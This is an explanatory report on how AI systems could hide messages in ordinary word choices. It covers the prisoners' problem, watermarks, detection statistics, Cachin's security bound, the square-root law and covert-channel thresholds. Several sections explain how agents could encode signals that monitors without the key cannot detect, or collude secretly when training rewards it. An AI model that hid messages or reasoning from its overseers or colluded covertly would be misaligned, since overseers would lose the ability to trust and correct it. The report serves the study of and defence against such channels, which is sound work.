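# Hidden signals between AI systems in ordinary word choices

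## How a hidden message can sit in ordinary wording

Two AI systems that exchange readable text can, at least in principle, hide a message in their choice of words. The text makes sense and serves its purpose, and most readers find nothing else in it, but a reader who knows what to look for can find the message. This is a form of steganography, the practice of hiding a message's existence, which people used in letters and telegrams long before computers.

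Hidden messages have become a practical concern because AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks for someone, now hand work to one another in plain language. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant that runs on a user's own device and can open their emails and health records. The assistant delegates a routine job to a second agent in the cloud, which doesn't need to know what is in those files. If an attacker has tampered with the assistant or planted instructions in something it read, its messages could depend on a private fact, such as whether a record contains a particular diagnosis, without mentioning it, and the cloud agent would still finish the job.

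A monitor, either a person or another model, now reads every outgoing message to catch forbidden content. It sees sensible messages about the task but not the private record behind each one, and showing it the record would disclose the information it is meant to protect. Could the wording alone convey the diagnosis without the monitor noticing?

### The prisoners' problem

This situation is usually explained with an example that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons gave in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. They can write to each other, but the warden checks every letter and delivers it only if he can read it in full and it looks innocent to him. So the prisoners have to hide the plan in letters he will deliver.

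*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) recounts that the story stood in for a real problem that was classified at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to verify arms treaties. A sensor could report the number of missiles, for example, but must not reveal their location, so each country had to work out how the other's equipment could smuggle out forbidden data along with the permitted data. In Simmons's own solution, described in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the hidden channel was in the extra data that proves a message is genuine, not in the wording. The prisoners could give up some of that proof and use the freed bits for hidden messages, leaving the open message unchanged.

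The same three roles apply to AI. The sender writes the message, the receiver is the system it is meant for, and the monitor does the warden's job. The sender and receiver can be the same model. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In principle, a model could write a chain of thought that helps it reach the answer while hiding the real content from anyone else who reads it.

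A passive monitor only reads messages, while an active one also changes them. Anderson and Petitcolas give an example from the age of telegrams. A censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" before sending the telegram on, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The recipient evidently attached different meanings to two words that the censor had treated as synonyms.

### Hiding a message and encrypting it

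Encryption stops an outsider from reading a message but doesn't hide that the message exists, and that alone often reveals too much. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of a soldier who exchanges encrypted messages with a hostile government, which would look suspicious even if nobody broke the cipher. They also mention a British police force that encrypted its radio traffic to stop criminals from eavesdropping, but the criminals reacted to the mere presence of encrypted signals nearby. An AI agent that sent its partner a block of unreadable characters would have the same problem, since a monitor could refuse to deliver it.

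Unlike encryption, steganography hides the existence of a message. It succeeds as long as the monitor has no reason to suspect that the text carries a second message. A sender can combine the two techniques by encrypting a message before hiding it, so that a monitor who finds it still cannot read it.

Under an old rule of cryptography, the designer of a scheme should assume that the monitor knows the method, and rely for security on a key, a secret known only to the sender and receiver. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes a steganographic system as three procedures. The first generates the key. The second takes the key, the hidden message and the conversation so far, and returns an innocent-looking text. The third takes the key, that text and the same conversation, and returns the hidden message.

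### Three synonyms, three bits

One logistics agent might tell another, "Delivery will begin on Monday, and the large crates are nearly ready." Three of these words have synonyms that would work just as well. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on what each word choice stands for.

| Word that stands for 0 | Word that stands for 1 |
|---|---|
| begin | start |
| large | big |
| nearly | almost |

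Two choices in each of three places give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the sentence, and the monitor learns the same thing about the crates from all eight. To send 101, the sender writes that delivery will *start* on Monday and that the *large* crates are *almost* ready. The receiver looks up the three words and gets 101.

The standard terms are easiest to fix on this example. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The hidden 101 is the payload, here three bits long, and the sentence about the crates is the cover text. The table is the code, the convention that links wordings to hidden meanings. A key could be three secret coin flips that sender and receiver both hold, with the two columns swapped in every row where the coin came up heads. A monitor who had somehow obtained the table but not the flips would read three digits off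 the sentence and learn nothing from them, because every payload would remain equally possible. (This holds only if sender and receiver use fresh flips each time.)

A text with *m* distinguishable versions can carry log₂ *m* bits, so a text with *n* places that each allow two wordings can carry *n* bits. Three bits can identify one item on a list of eight, and one bit is enough to convey the diagnosis in the assistant's files.

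The example overstates how much the method can hide, because ordinary prose has fewer interchangeable words than one might expect. In Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, an explainer from a media company, only eight of the 55 words in a sample paragraph are likely spots for a similar word. With two options at each spot, the paragraph could carry at most eight bits, and the options are not equally likely, which lowers the capacity further.

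A sender can hide less information if it has to keep to its usual word choices. Suppose it normally writes "start" nine times out of ten and "begin" the rest of the time. Encoding random bits in that choice would make it write "begin" half the time, and a monitor who knew its style would notice after enough messages. If the sender keeps to its usual proportions, each choice between the two words can carry only about 0.47 bits on average, instead of one.

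### Formatting, wording and meaning

A signal can also be hidden in a text's formatting, which is the simplest place to put one. According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Margaret Thatcher apparently became so irritated by leaks of cabinet papers in the 1980s that she had the government's word processors programmed to mark documents through the spacing between words, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its source. Digital text can also carry signals in invisible characters, or in letters that look identical on screen but have different codes inside the computer. Yan and colleagues point out that copying and pasting the text or converting the file can erase such signals, and that statistical tests on the spacing can find them.

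A wording channel hides a message in the choice between phrasings that mean the same thing. They can differ in synonyms or sentence structure, such as whether "on Monday" opens or closes the sentence. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment in a simulated market, where one AI seller made short remarks about trading conditions. A feature of the wording, unrelated to the remark's topic, signaled to a partner whether to hold or lower its price, while the remark read as small talk to the other sellers.

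A meaning channel hides a signal in what the message says. The logistics agent could mention the crates, leave them out, or add that the road is wet, and each version could be true while also standing for something else under a code. The difference between wording and meaning matters mostly because one defence is to use a paraphraser, a model that rewrites each message in new words before delivery. Denamganaï defines an ideal paraphraser as one whose output depends on the original message only through its meaning. Such a paraphraser destroys any signal in the wording channel but leaves the meaning channel untouched, because a faithful rewrite would still mention the wet road.

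No real paraphraser is ideal, partly because the border between wording and meaning is not sharp. "Large" can replace "big" in "big crate" but not in "big brother", which usually means an older brother. Synonym choice counts as wording in this report, but the older literature draws the line elsewhere. *A Survey On Semantic Steganography Systems* (2022) uses "semantic" for methods that exploit the redundancy of words, which would put synonym choice under meaning.

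The discussion below is mainly about signals hidden in wording, which readers normally overlook. A monitor already reads for meaning, and a simple program can strip out odd formatting. Signals hidden in meaning come up again where rewriting is discussed as a defence, because rewriting preserves meaning.

### How a language model picks its words

Language models are well suited to this kind of signal because of how they write. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, write the probabilities as *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₍<ₜ₎), the chance of each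 possible token at position *t* given everything before it.

How much freedom this leaves depends on the sentence. After "The capital of Germany is", an example from Raschka (2026), in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, the draw comes out as "Berlin" nearly every time. After "The weather today is cold and", Raschka gives these illustrative probabilities:

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
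| grey | 0.50 |
| overcast | 0.30 |
| gloomy | 0.15 |
| cloudy | 0.05 |

Entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, is the usual measure of the freedom in such a choice. For these four numbers it is about 1.65 bits, which is also the most, on average, that a sender could hide in this one word without changing how often each word turns up. For "Berlin" the figure is close to zero. The capacity for hidden messages may shrink as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow the choice further.

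Companies already hide signals in ordinary word choices for a harmless purpose. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude mark their text with a watermark, a pattern in word choice that only someone with the key can detect. Anthropic lists its recent Claude Fable 5.2 among the models that carry it. Anthropic explains that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness used to pick among words. Each word carries little evidence, so the watermark works poorly on short samples, and the key holder can use it only to estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of the text.

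Watermarks show that ordinary prose in everyday use can carry a signal that readers miss, but they don't show whether a model can hide a message by itself. The company's software places the watermark during the random draw, which happens outside the model. A model acting by itself would normally have no control over the random numbers, so it would have to shift its own probabilities towards the right words, at the right places, while also doing its task.

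### What would have to be true

Hidden messages between AI systems are a real danger only if the systems can encode and decode them, they share a code, the messages survive any defences, and the systems have some reason to use them.

The better a message has to be hidden, the harder it is to encode. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) lists the special skills that different schemes require. Altering words in an existing text requires none of them. A scheme that no statistical test could catch requires the model to simulate its own token probabilities and store a long random key, among other things. The receiver also needs skill, because a message can do harm only if someone can decode it.

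Even two very capable models need a shared code to pass hidden messages. Someone can supply the code in their instructions, as Denamganaï did for the sellers, or it might arise in training or through repeated interaction. It might also come from shared background knowledge. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, points to choices that stand out so clearly that two parties can settle on them without discussion.

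The defences range from a monitor that only reads the text to paraphrasers and tests of how the receiver behaves. Reading for strangeness is the weakest, because a well-made hidden message can look entirely normal and strange text may contain no message at all. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a passage of very odd reasoning by OpenAI's o3 and leaves open whether it encodes anything or is a harmless quirk.

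AI systems also need a reason to send hidden messages. Anwar and colleagues observe that such messages are generally a means to some other end, as the prisoners' letters were to the escape. In the case of the assistant with the health records, that end is a human attacker's. Motwani and colleagues use simple arithmetic to show how a reason could also arise with no attacker and no intent to deceive. Suppose training scores two trading agents on profit, minus a penalty if a monitor catches them colluding (cooperating secretly against the interests of the people who run them). If honest trading earns 10, collusion earns 14 and the penalty is 6, honest agents score 10, agents that collude openly score 8, and agents that collude in secret score 14. Training that rewards higher scores therefore favours secret collusion. With a penalty of 2, open collusion would also beat honesty, which the paper's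 general ranking overlooks, but secret collusion would still score highest.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that hiding signals doesn't make the agents worse at trading and that the monitor never catches them. If encoding did hurt their trading, or if a paraphraser garbled one signal in three, the 14 would fall, and if it fell far enough, honest trading would earn more.

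## How weak biases over many words add up to a readable signal

In the crates example, the sender chose each word outright, and each word carried a full bit. A language model that hides a message by itself may fit much less into each word. It might only slightly favour "start" over "begin", and do the same with other word pairs throughout a long text. The receiver then can't read the message from any single word, only from the totals. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, compare this kind of signal to the temperature of a gas, which no single molecule has.

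### Counting matches

Suppose a text has *n* places where two wordings are equally natural, and a code marks one of the two as favoured in each place. To send a 1, the sender picks the favoured wording with probability 1/2 + ε. To send a 0, it does so with probability 1/2 − ε. The receiver counts the places where the text has the favoured wording and reads a 1 if they make up more than half.

Without a hidden message, the count behaves like the number of heads in *n* fair coin flips. It averages *n*/2, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far it strays from that average, is √*n*/2. A sender of a 1 raises the average by ε*n*. Measured in standard deviations, the shift is

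*z* = ε*n* ÷ (√*n*/2) = 2ε√*n*

The shift grows in proportion to *n* and the random variation only in proportion to √*n*, so even a tiny bias stands out in a long enough text. With ε = 0.05, the sender uses the favoured wording 55 times in 100 instead of 50:

| Places | Average by chance | Average when sending a 1 | Standard deviation | *z* | Chance of misreading the bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
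| 100 | 50 | 55 | 5 | 1 | 16% |
| 400 | 200 | 220 | 10 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 1,600 | 800 | 880 | 20 | 4 | 0.003% |

With 400 places, the receiver misreads a 1 only if the count falls by chance from the expected 220 to below 200, a drop of two standard deviations. A sender who halves the bias needs four times as many places for the same reliability. In Every's sample paragraph, about one word in seven had a likely substitute, so 400 places would take about 2,750 words, which is a long report or many short messages between two agents.

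### Bits per choice

With the same bias, even the best code can carry at most 1 − *H*(1/2 + ε) bits per choice, a limit that information theory calls the capacity. Here *H*(*p*) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*. For ε = 0.05, *H* is about 0.993, which leaves about 0.007 bits per choice and at most about 2.9 bits in 400 choices. Motwani and colleagues count a hidden channel as useful if the receiver's estimate shares any information at all with the payload. By that standard, even a single choice biased 55 to 45 is useful, though it carries too little information to be of much practical use.

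For small biases, the capacity per choice is close to 2.9ε², so halving the bias cuts it to about a quarter. The total capacity over *n* places is about 0.72*z*² bits. A sender that halves its bias and writes four times as much can therefore send about the same amount of information.

Plain repetition, where all 400 places carry the same bit, wastes most of this capacity. The receiver gets one bit that is wrong 2.3% of the time, which is worth 1 − *H*(0.023), or about 0.84 bits. With 1,600 places, the limit rises to about 11.6 bits, but repetition still delivers just under one, because the extra text only makes the receiver more certain of the same bit.

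The sender could instead divide the 1,600 places into four blocks and send four bits, each with a 2.3% chance of error. Better codes assign each possible payload its own pattern of favoured wordings across the whole text, and the receiver picks the pattern that best fits the text. Even these codes approach the capacity only over very long texts, so a sender could not count on getting 2.9 bits through 400 places.

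Spreading several bits across a whole text can require more words than giving each bit its own block. An appendix to *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a scheme in which each bit of the payload has its own key. For each word, the sender picks at random one of the *k* keys whose bits are 1, and leans towards the words that key favours. Each of those bits then gets only 1/*k* of the bias. With five such bits, a preference of 55% shrinks to 51% for each one. The text needed grows with the inverse square of the bias, so the sender has to write 25 times as much as for a single bit, whereas five separate blocks would take five times as much. The scheme needs more text because the receiver doesn't know which words belong to which bit, and so has to count every word for every bit.

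### A monitor that knows the code

A monitor that has the code can make the same count as the receiver, but its task is harder. The receiver assumes there is a message and only has to tell a count of 220 from one of 180, which are four standard deviations apart. The monitor has to tell either count from 200, the count expected without a message, which is only two standard deviations away.

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm only when a count is so far from the expected number (200 for a message with 400 places) that innocent text produces such a count one time in a hundred. It then catches about 28% of the messages with 400 places and about 92% of those with 1,600. With 400 places, the receiver reads the bit correctly almost every time, and the monitor usually misses the message.

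A sender that can manage only weak biases has to push hundreds of word choices in the same direction to convey one bit. A monitor with the code can detect this by counting how many choices go each way. In the crates example, each word carried its own bit, so a monitor with the table would find no such repetition if the payload looked random.

*SimpleMark* (2026), a paper on watermarks that carry several bits, uses a short proof to show how much detection depends on the key. Suppose there are *N* equally likely texts, and the key determines which one the sender writes. Averaged over all keys, the sender writes each text equally often, as an innocent writer would. But anyone with the key can check whether a text is the one it selects. The sender's text always matches, while an innocent writer's matches only one time in *N*.

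### A monitor that pools messages

Without the code, a monitor learns nothing from a single message. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible codes for 400 places, and whatever the text is, one of them fits it perfectly. The monitor can learn something if the sender reuses one code and the monitor saves the messages.

If most messages carry the same bit, the same words turn up too often. To detect a 55% preference at four standard deviations, the monitor would need 1,600 messages if it looked at only one place. It needs far fewer if it combines the places. The direction of each preference is unknown, so the monitor squares the deviations and adds them up. If the same 400 places recur in every message, the total is four standard deviations above chance after about 30 messages.

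Suppose instead that the sender sends 0s and 1s equally often. The two leanings then cancel, so each word appears as often as it should, but messages with slightly too much "start" also tend to have slightly too much "big". The correlation between any two places is 4ε², or 0.01, which is far too small to see in one pair. But 400 places make 79,800 pairs, and the sum of their squared correlations over about 200 messages is again four standard deviations above the value expected by chance.

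These figures overstate how well a monitor can detect a signal, because they assume that word choices in innocent text are independent and evenly split. A writer who wants to sound formal picks both "commence" and "assist" without any code. Even splits are also rare. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) notes that a fixed key can favour word sequences that are already common in ordinary language, which moves the share of matches in unmarked text from 0.5 to, for example, 0.505. By the formula above, that difference alone gives *z* = 4 after 160,000 places. To guard against such false alarms, the researchers tried 50 keys on 100 unmarked texts for each setting and kept the key whose results were closest to chance.

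Such counts can't detect some codes. In an example from Li and colleagues, two places together carry one full bit. The sender takes both words from the same column of the table to send a 0 and from different columns to send a 1. Whichever bit the sender sends, each place on its own is split evenly between the columns. If 0s and 1s are equally common, all four combinations of columns are equally common too.

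A monitor that can question the sender doesn't have to wait for messages to accumulate. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes statistical tests that look for a watermark without its key, by sending the model many queries. The tests gave no grounds to conclude that GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro had a watermark.

### A key that changes every time

Now suppose that sender and receiver share a long list of secret coin flips and use a fresh one for each word choice in each message to decide which wording to favour. Half the time the flip favours "start", and the sender writes it with probability 0.55. The other half it favours "begin", and the probability of "start" is 0.45, so the average is exactly 0.5. The same averaging makes every combination of words equally likely, so pooling messages doesn't help an observer who lacks the flips. The receiver, who has them,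 still counts 220 matches.

Under these conditions, a weak bias has no advantage over a strong one. The sender could choose the favoured wording every time and send one bit per place, as in the crates example with a key, and the monitor would still detect nothing. A weak bias matters when the sender can only shift its choices slightly, or when it has to reuse a code.

An uneven natural split or a reused key can bring the trace back. Random flips would visibly flatten an uneven split, such as the nine-to-one preference for "start". On reused keys, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, studied watermarks that leave the probabilities of a single reply unchanged when averaged over keys. They proved that no such watermark can do the same over many replies if keys repeat. In the extreme case, a model that gets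 the same prompt with the same key writes the same reply again.

Using a new key for each text makes a watermark harder to check reliably, because the person checking doesn't know which key to try. If a test has a 1% false-alarm rate with one key, trying 100 keys and keeping the best result raises it to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Two agents that number their messages avoid this problem, since the receiver knows which part of their shared list comes next. But they need a list as long as their whole correspondence, and both must keep to the same place in it.

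### Cachin's definition of security

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, put all of this in one framework. The monitor is a passive reader who has to decide between two hypotheses: either the text comes from the distribution of innocent texts, *P*_C, or it comes from the distribution of texts with something hidden in them, *P*_S. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy between the two,

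*D* = Σ *P*_C(*x*) log₂ [*P*_C(*x*) / *P*_S(*x*)]

where the sum runs over all possible texts *x*. This is the average, over innocent texts, of how strongly a text speaks for innocence. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, and Cachin then calls the scheme perfectly secure. Otherwise an upper limit on *D* says how secure it is.

The definition is useful because no analysis of a text can increase *D*, however clever it is. That limits every monitor at once. If α is the share of innocent texts it flags and β the share of hidden messages it misses, then

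α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ *D*

When *D* = 0, a monitor that flags 1% of innocent texts also flags exactly 1% of texts with hidden messages, which is no better than flagging texts at random. A monitor that never flags an innocent text misses at least a fraction 2^(−*D*) of the texts with hidden messages, or at least half when *D* is one bit.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) applies a simpler form of the limit to AI agents run by different organisations, where a monitor sees only what the agents send and do. The detection rate can be at most α + √(*D*/2), with *D* in natural logarithms. To keep the monitor within five percentage points of chance, the sender must hold *D* to 0.005. A single choice at 55 to 45 already brings *D* to that level if the monitor knows the code and the bit. Over 400 choices *D* comes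 to about 2, and the formula then allows a detection rate above 100%, so it is useful mainly for very faint signals. Ghanem also shows that the maximum detection rate is lower for a monitor who sees only part of the traffic. If the messages are independent and the monitor sees a quarter of them, the term √(*D*/2) falls by half.

*P*_S depends on what the monitor knows. It is the distribution under the key if the monitor holds that key, and the average over all possible keys otherwise. This is why fresh coin flips can bring *D* down to zero for a monitor without the key while someone with the key reads the message.

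In practice, the weak point of Cachin's framework is its assumption that *P*_C, the distribution of innocent text, is known. Anwar and colleagues object that this is circular for a model's chain of thought, because collecting innocent examples requires already knowing which ones hide nothing. Normal reasoning also differs a good deal between models, so examples from one may not work for another.

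### Batch steganography and pooled detection

A sender with many messages has to decide how to spread a payload over them. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* posed this problem for images. A criminal hides a little data in some of the photographs on a hard disk, and the police have an imperfect detector. If they test each picture separately, they will get plenty of false alarms even from an innocent person's disk, so they have to combine the results into one verdict on the whole collection. Ker called the criminal's task batch steganography and the police's task pooled steganalysis, or pooled detection.

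The simplest way to pool is to count how many pictures test positive. In a collection with no hidden data, about half do, since the detector's errors go either way. Hidden data pushes the count up. For *N* pictures, the count's distance from chance is 2√*N* times the average bias per picture, the same formula as for the receiver's count of matching words. Ker was surprised to find that the criminal's best response is to fill a few pictures completely and leave the others alone, because a full picture adds only one positive to the count, barely more than a lightly loaded one.

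This advice depends on which test the police use. If they average the detector's readings instead of counting positives, it makes no difference how the criminal spreads the data. If they compare how likely the readings are with and without hidden data, the criminal does best to spread a very small payload thinly and concentrate a larger one. If they also look for single pictures with extreme readings, they would catch a criminal who fills a few pictures to capacity.

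In every version with reasonably well-behaved detector errors, the total payload the criminal can hide in *N* pictures at a given risk grows only as √*N*. Ker tested this on 14,000 photographs with tens of millions of simulated detections. Detection was just starting to work, though still poorly, in three of the settings: 10 pictures with 1% of their total capacity in use, 100 pictures with 0.3%, and 1,000 pictures with 0.1%. These payloads were equal to the full capacity of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 picture, so a hundred times as many pictures could hold only ten times as much hidden data at about the same risk.

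A pooled detector is also very sensitive to small errors in its baseline. In these photographs the detector's average error was a harmless 0.00018, but for some other kinds of picture it reached 0.005 or more. Ker points out that such an error looks exactly like a small payload hidden in every picture, and it causes many false alarms in a large collection. A natural preference for certain words causes the same problem in text. Training the detector on the right kind of innocent material removes the problem, if the monitor can get that material.

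### The square-root law

*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) gives a general form of the result, known as the square-root law. Each of *n* places independently takes one of two values, and the first value normally has probability *p*. The sender uses about *m* of the places, scattered at random, and in those the first value has a different probability, *q*. If *m* grows faster than √*n*, a monitor can eventually detect the message with arbitrarily few errors. If *m* grows more slowly than √*n*, every test eventually does no better than chance.

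Hidden data moves the average count of the first value by *m*(*q* − *p*), while random variation is of the order of √*n*. Once the shift is many times larger than the variation, a monitor can set a threshold between the average counts with and without hidden data and make almost no errors. The relative entropy for all *n* places together is roughly proportional to *m*²/*n*. If *m* grows more slowly than √*n*, the relative entropy shrinks to zero, and Cachin's limit on the monitor's errors then implies that the monitor can do little better than guess.

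Take the sender who normally writes "start" nine times in ten. In the places it uses for hidden bits it writes "start" half the time, so *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5. Over 400 places, the monitor expects 360 uses of "start", with a standard deviation of 6. If the sender accepts a shift of one standard deviation, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate will catch it about 9% of the time. That allows the following payloads:

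| Places | Hidden bits | Share of places used |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15 | 3.75% |
| 40,000 | 150 | 0.375% |
| 4,000,000 | 1,500 | 0.0375% |

An imperfect sender therefore has no safe rate, in bits per word, that it can keep up forever. The fixed covert rate that Ghanem describes, below which no outside test can beat chance, can hold only for a limited amount of traffic, because the threshold falls as the monitor's records get longer.

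The law assumes that places in a text are independent, which is not true of real text, but *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* extends it to sequences in which each element depends on the one before. The law also requires sender and receiver to share a large key, because the receiver has to know which places to read. Picking 15 places out of 400 at random takes about 89 bits of shared secret, far more than the 15 bits it hides. Ker reports a proof that the key must grow at least in proportion to the payload. With a shorter key, the possible sets of places are few enough for the monitor to exploit. The monitor, in turn, has to know *p* very accurately, or the error in its estimate will hide the shift it is looking for.

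Experiments on images mostly agree with the square root law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports a close fit for four detection methods. But *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) describes earlier tests in which the sender had the monitor's own detector and used it to choose where to hide data. The safe payload then grew roughly as *n*^0.85, where *n* is the number of images, in collections of up to 16,000. At that rate, a hundred times as many images can hold about 50 times as much data, instead of ten. This is probably because a fair number of images hardly affect the detector however much data they contain. When sender and monitor used different detectors, the payload generally grew more slowly, whichever of them had the better one. The square root law therefore applies to a sender that spreads its payload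 without regard to the detector, and a sender that knows which images the detector handles poorly can hide more.

### How a language model might escape the law

The law depends on *q* differing from *p*. If the sender can make them equal, the shift disappears and the safe payload grows in proportion to *n*. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (Wang and Moulin, 2007) defines perfect security as this equality. Text with a hidden message must have exactly the same distribution as innocent text, so that no statistical test can tell the two apart.

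*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that neither side will ever know the true distribution of digital media as complex as photographs, and that perfect schemes for hiding messages in them will probably never exist. Text from a language model is different, because the software that draws each word already has the exact probabilities. A sender with access to them can replace the random draw with an encrypted payload so that "start" still comes up nine times in ten. Each choice can then carry up to 0.47 bits, which makes about 188 bits in 400 places and nearly 19,000 in 40,000. The imperfect sender could risk only 15 bits in 400 places and 150 in 40,000.

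The escape works only if the monitor regards the model's own output as normal, as it often would for an AI agent. But *A Plug-and-Play Method for Improving Imperceptibility and Capacity* (2024) finds that the probabilities of language models don't match real texts well. If the text is supposed to read like human writing, a scheme that follows the model faithfully reproduces its mistakes, and a monitor with enough human text for comparison can detect them.

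This method works better for a program that runs the model than for the model itself, which doesn't control the draw and would have to simulate its own probabilities. A model that can't do this could write drafts until one happens to encode the payload. This requires no knowledge of the probabilities and leaves the distribution almost intact, but Ker notes that it takes a great deal of work and suits only very small payloads. Each extra bit doubles the average number of drafts, so ten bits would take about a thousand.

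## Why one or two bits can do harm

By the same arithmetic, hiding a single bit takes two drafts on average, which almost any model could do. Computer security researchers have had to decide how much such tiny channels matter since the 1970s, and they have usually concluded that a small enough leak is tolerable.

### The exact amount of a bill

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to let a program work on confidential data without leaking it. In the paper's example, a customer gives data to a service, a program that someone else owns. The owner must not see the data but has to get a copy of the bill, and the service can encode data in the amount billed.

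Suppose a fair price could be anything from $100.00 to $109.99. The customer would accept any of these 1,000 amounts, so the choice among them can carry almost ten bits. Rounding to whole dollars leaves ten amounts, or 3.3 bits. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take more drastic measures. Unlike a wrong result, a leak leaves no evidence, so the customer would probably never find out.

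To close the channel completely, the customer can calculate the bill from published prices, and the service can only accept or refuse it. Lampson called this masking. A program can also signal through side effects, such as how heavily it loads the computer. Masking those means forcing the program to behave as the customer specifies, for example by slowing it down, which can take a lot of resources. If the customer can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead, which takes fewer resources.

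Lampson used "covert channel" only for such side effects and called the bill a "legitimate" channel. The wording of an agent's message is more like the bill, since the message has to reach the receiver and the sender decides exactly what is in it.

The US Defense Department put numbers on the cheaper alternative. Its 1985 criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, include *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which sets three thresholds:

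| Capacity of the channel | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | Too high for a system to count as secure |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| Above 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to record its use, where possible |

Many computer terminals of the time ran at about 100 bits per second. The guideline tolerates slower channels because narrowing them often slows the system down for legitimate users. But a channel that carries one bit per second can leak 86,400 bits a day. It can send a 128-bit encryption key in just over two minutes and the answer to a yes-or-no question in one second.

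Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, objected to judging a channel by its capacity alone, because capacity is a long-run average. They described a channel in which the first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Its capacity is zero, yet it delivers four bits without error in 15 ticks. They proposed a second test, the "small message criterion", which specifies how many bits a system may leak, how quickly and how accurately. *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* separates systems compromised by a small, fixed leak from those compromised only if data keeps leaking fast enough.

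Designers of AI agents still tolerate one bit of influence or leakage. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a system that tracks where an agent's data came from. An isolated model can read an untrusted document for the agent, with its reply restricted to yes or no. A security policy may then let that reply influence important actions because the document contributes at most one bit. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that most mechanisms for controlling information flow tolerate at least one leaked bit per run, which can escape through whether the program finishes. But if a yes or no decides whether a payment goes out, an attacker who controls that one bit can trigger or block the payment.

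### Choosing the most damaging fact

Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting the number of leaked bits no longer limits harm once the sender and receiver can reason about what to leak, and calls this the strategic confinement problem.

The argument starts with a bill produced by a program too complicated for the customer to run or check. The customer can tell only whether the amount is plausible, so masking is impossible. The only guarantee left is that the total leak cannot exceed the information one bill can carry times the number of bills.

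Now suppose that the service and its owner are agents that can reason and know much the same things about the world. A few facts in a customer's file obviously matter more than the rest, and each agent can expect the other to see that. A choice that stands out in this way is called a Schelling point. If the agents settle on a fact like this, the sender doesn't have to use any bits to identify it and can send only the answer. The old guarantee still holds, since no more bits get out than before, but the sender has used them where they do the most damage.

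Suppose the owner of a service that draws up repayment plans also collects debts. A customer's file has 2,000 characters of eight bits each, or 16,000 bits, and the customer has managed to limit the leak to one bit, 0.006% of the file. An arbitrary bit might reveal only whether the house number is odd, but an agent that has read the whole file can judge from the income, debts and missed payments whether the customer will default, and use the bit to send that judgment. The 400 slightly biased word choices from the earlier example would be enough to send it.

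If 5% of customers default, revealing whether a particular customer defaults takes only 0.29 bits on average, because the answer is usually no. For a diagnosis that one person in a thousand has, the average is 0.011 bits. A sender that encodes the answers for many people together can get close to these averages, so the rarer a damaging fact is, the less capacity it needs per person.

A limit on bits still protects some secrets. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines a measure by which a leak of ℓ bits makes a correct guess about any fact at most 2^ℓ times as likely. One bit can therefore turn a 50% guess into a certainty, but it raises the chance of guessing a random 40-bit password only from about one in a trillion to two in a trillion.

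How much a limit protects depends on how it counts leaked bits. Issa and colleagues use an example from earlier work to compare two channels that leak information about an 80-bit key. The first reveals the entire key one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise. The second always reveals the same 11 bits. By the usual average measure, the first leaks about 10.2 bits and the second 11. But an attacker can guess the key at least one time in eight with the first channel, and only one time in 2⁶⁹ with the second.

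*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) weights each guess by what the attacker gains from it. Leaking ℓ bits still multiplies the expected gain by at most 2^ℓ, a result that *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) calls the "miracle" theorem. If the gain represents harm to the customer, one leaked bit can at most double the expected harm a receiver could have done without it.

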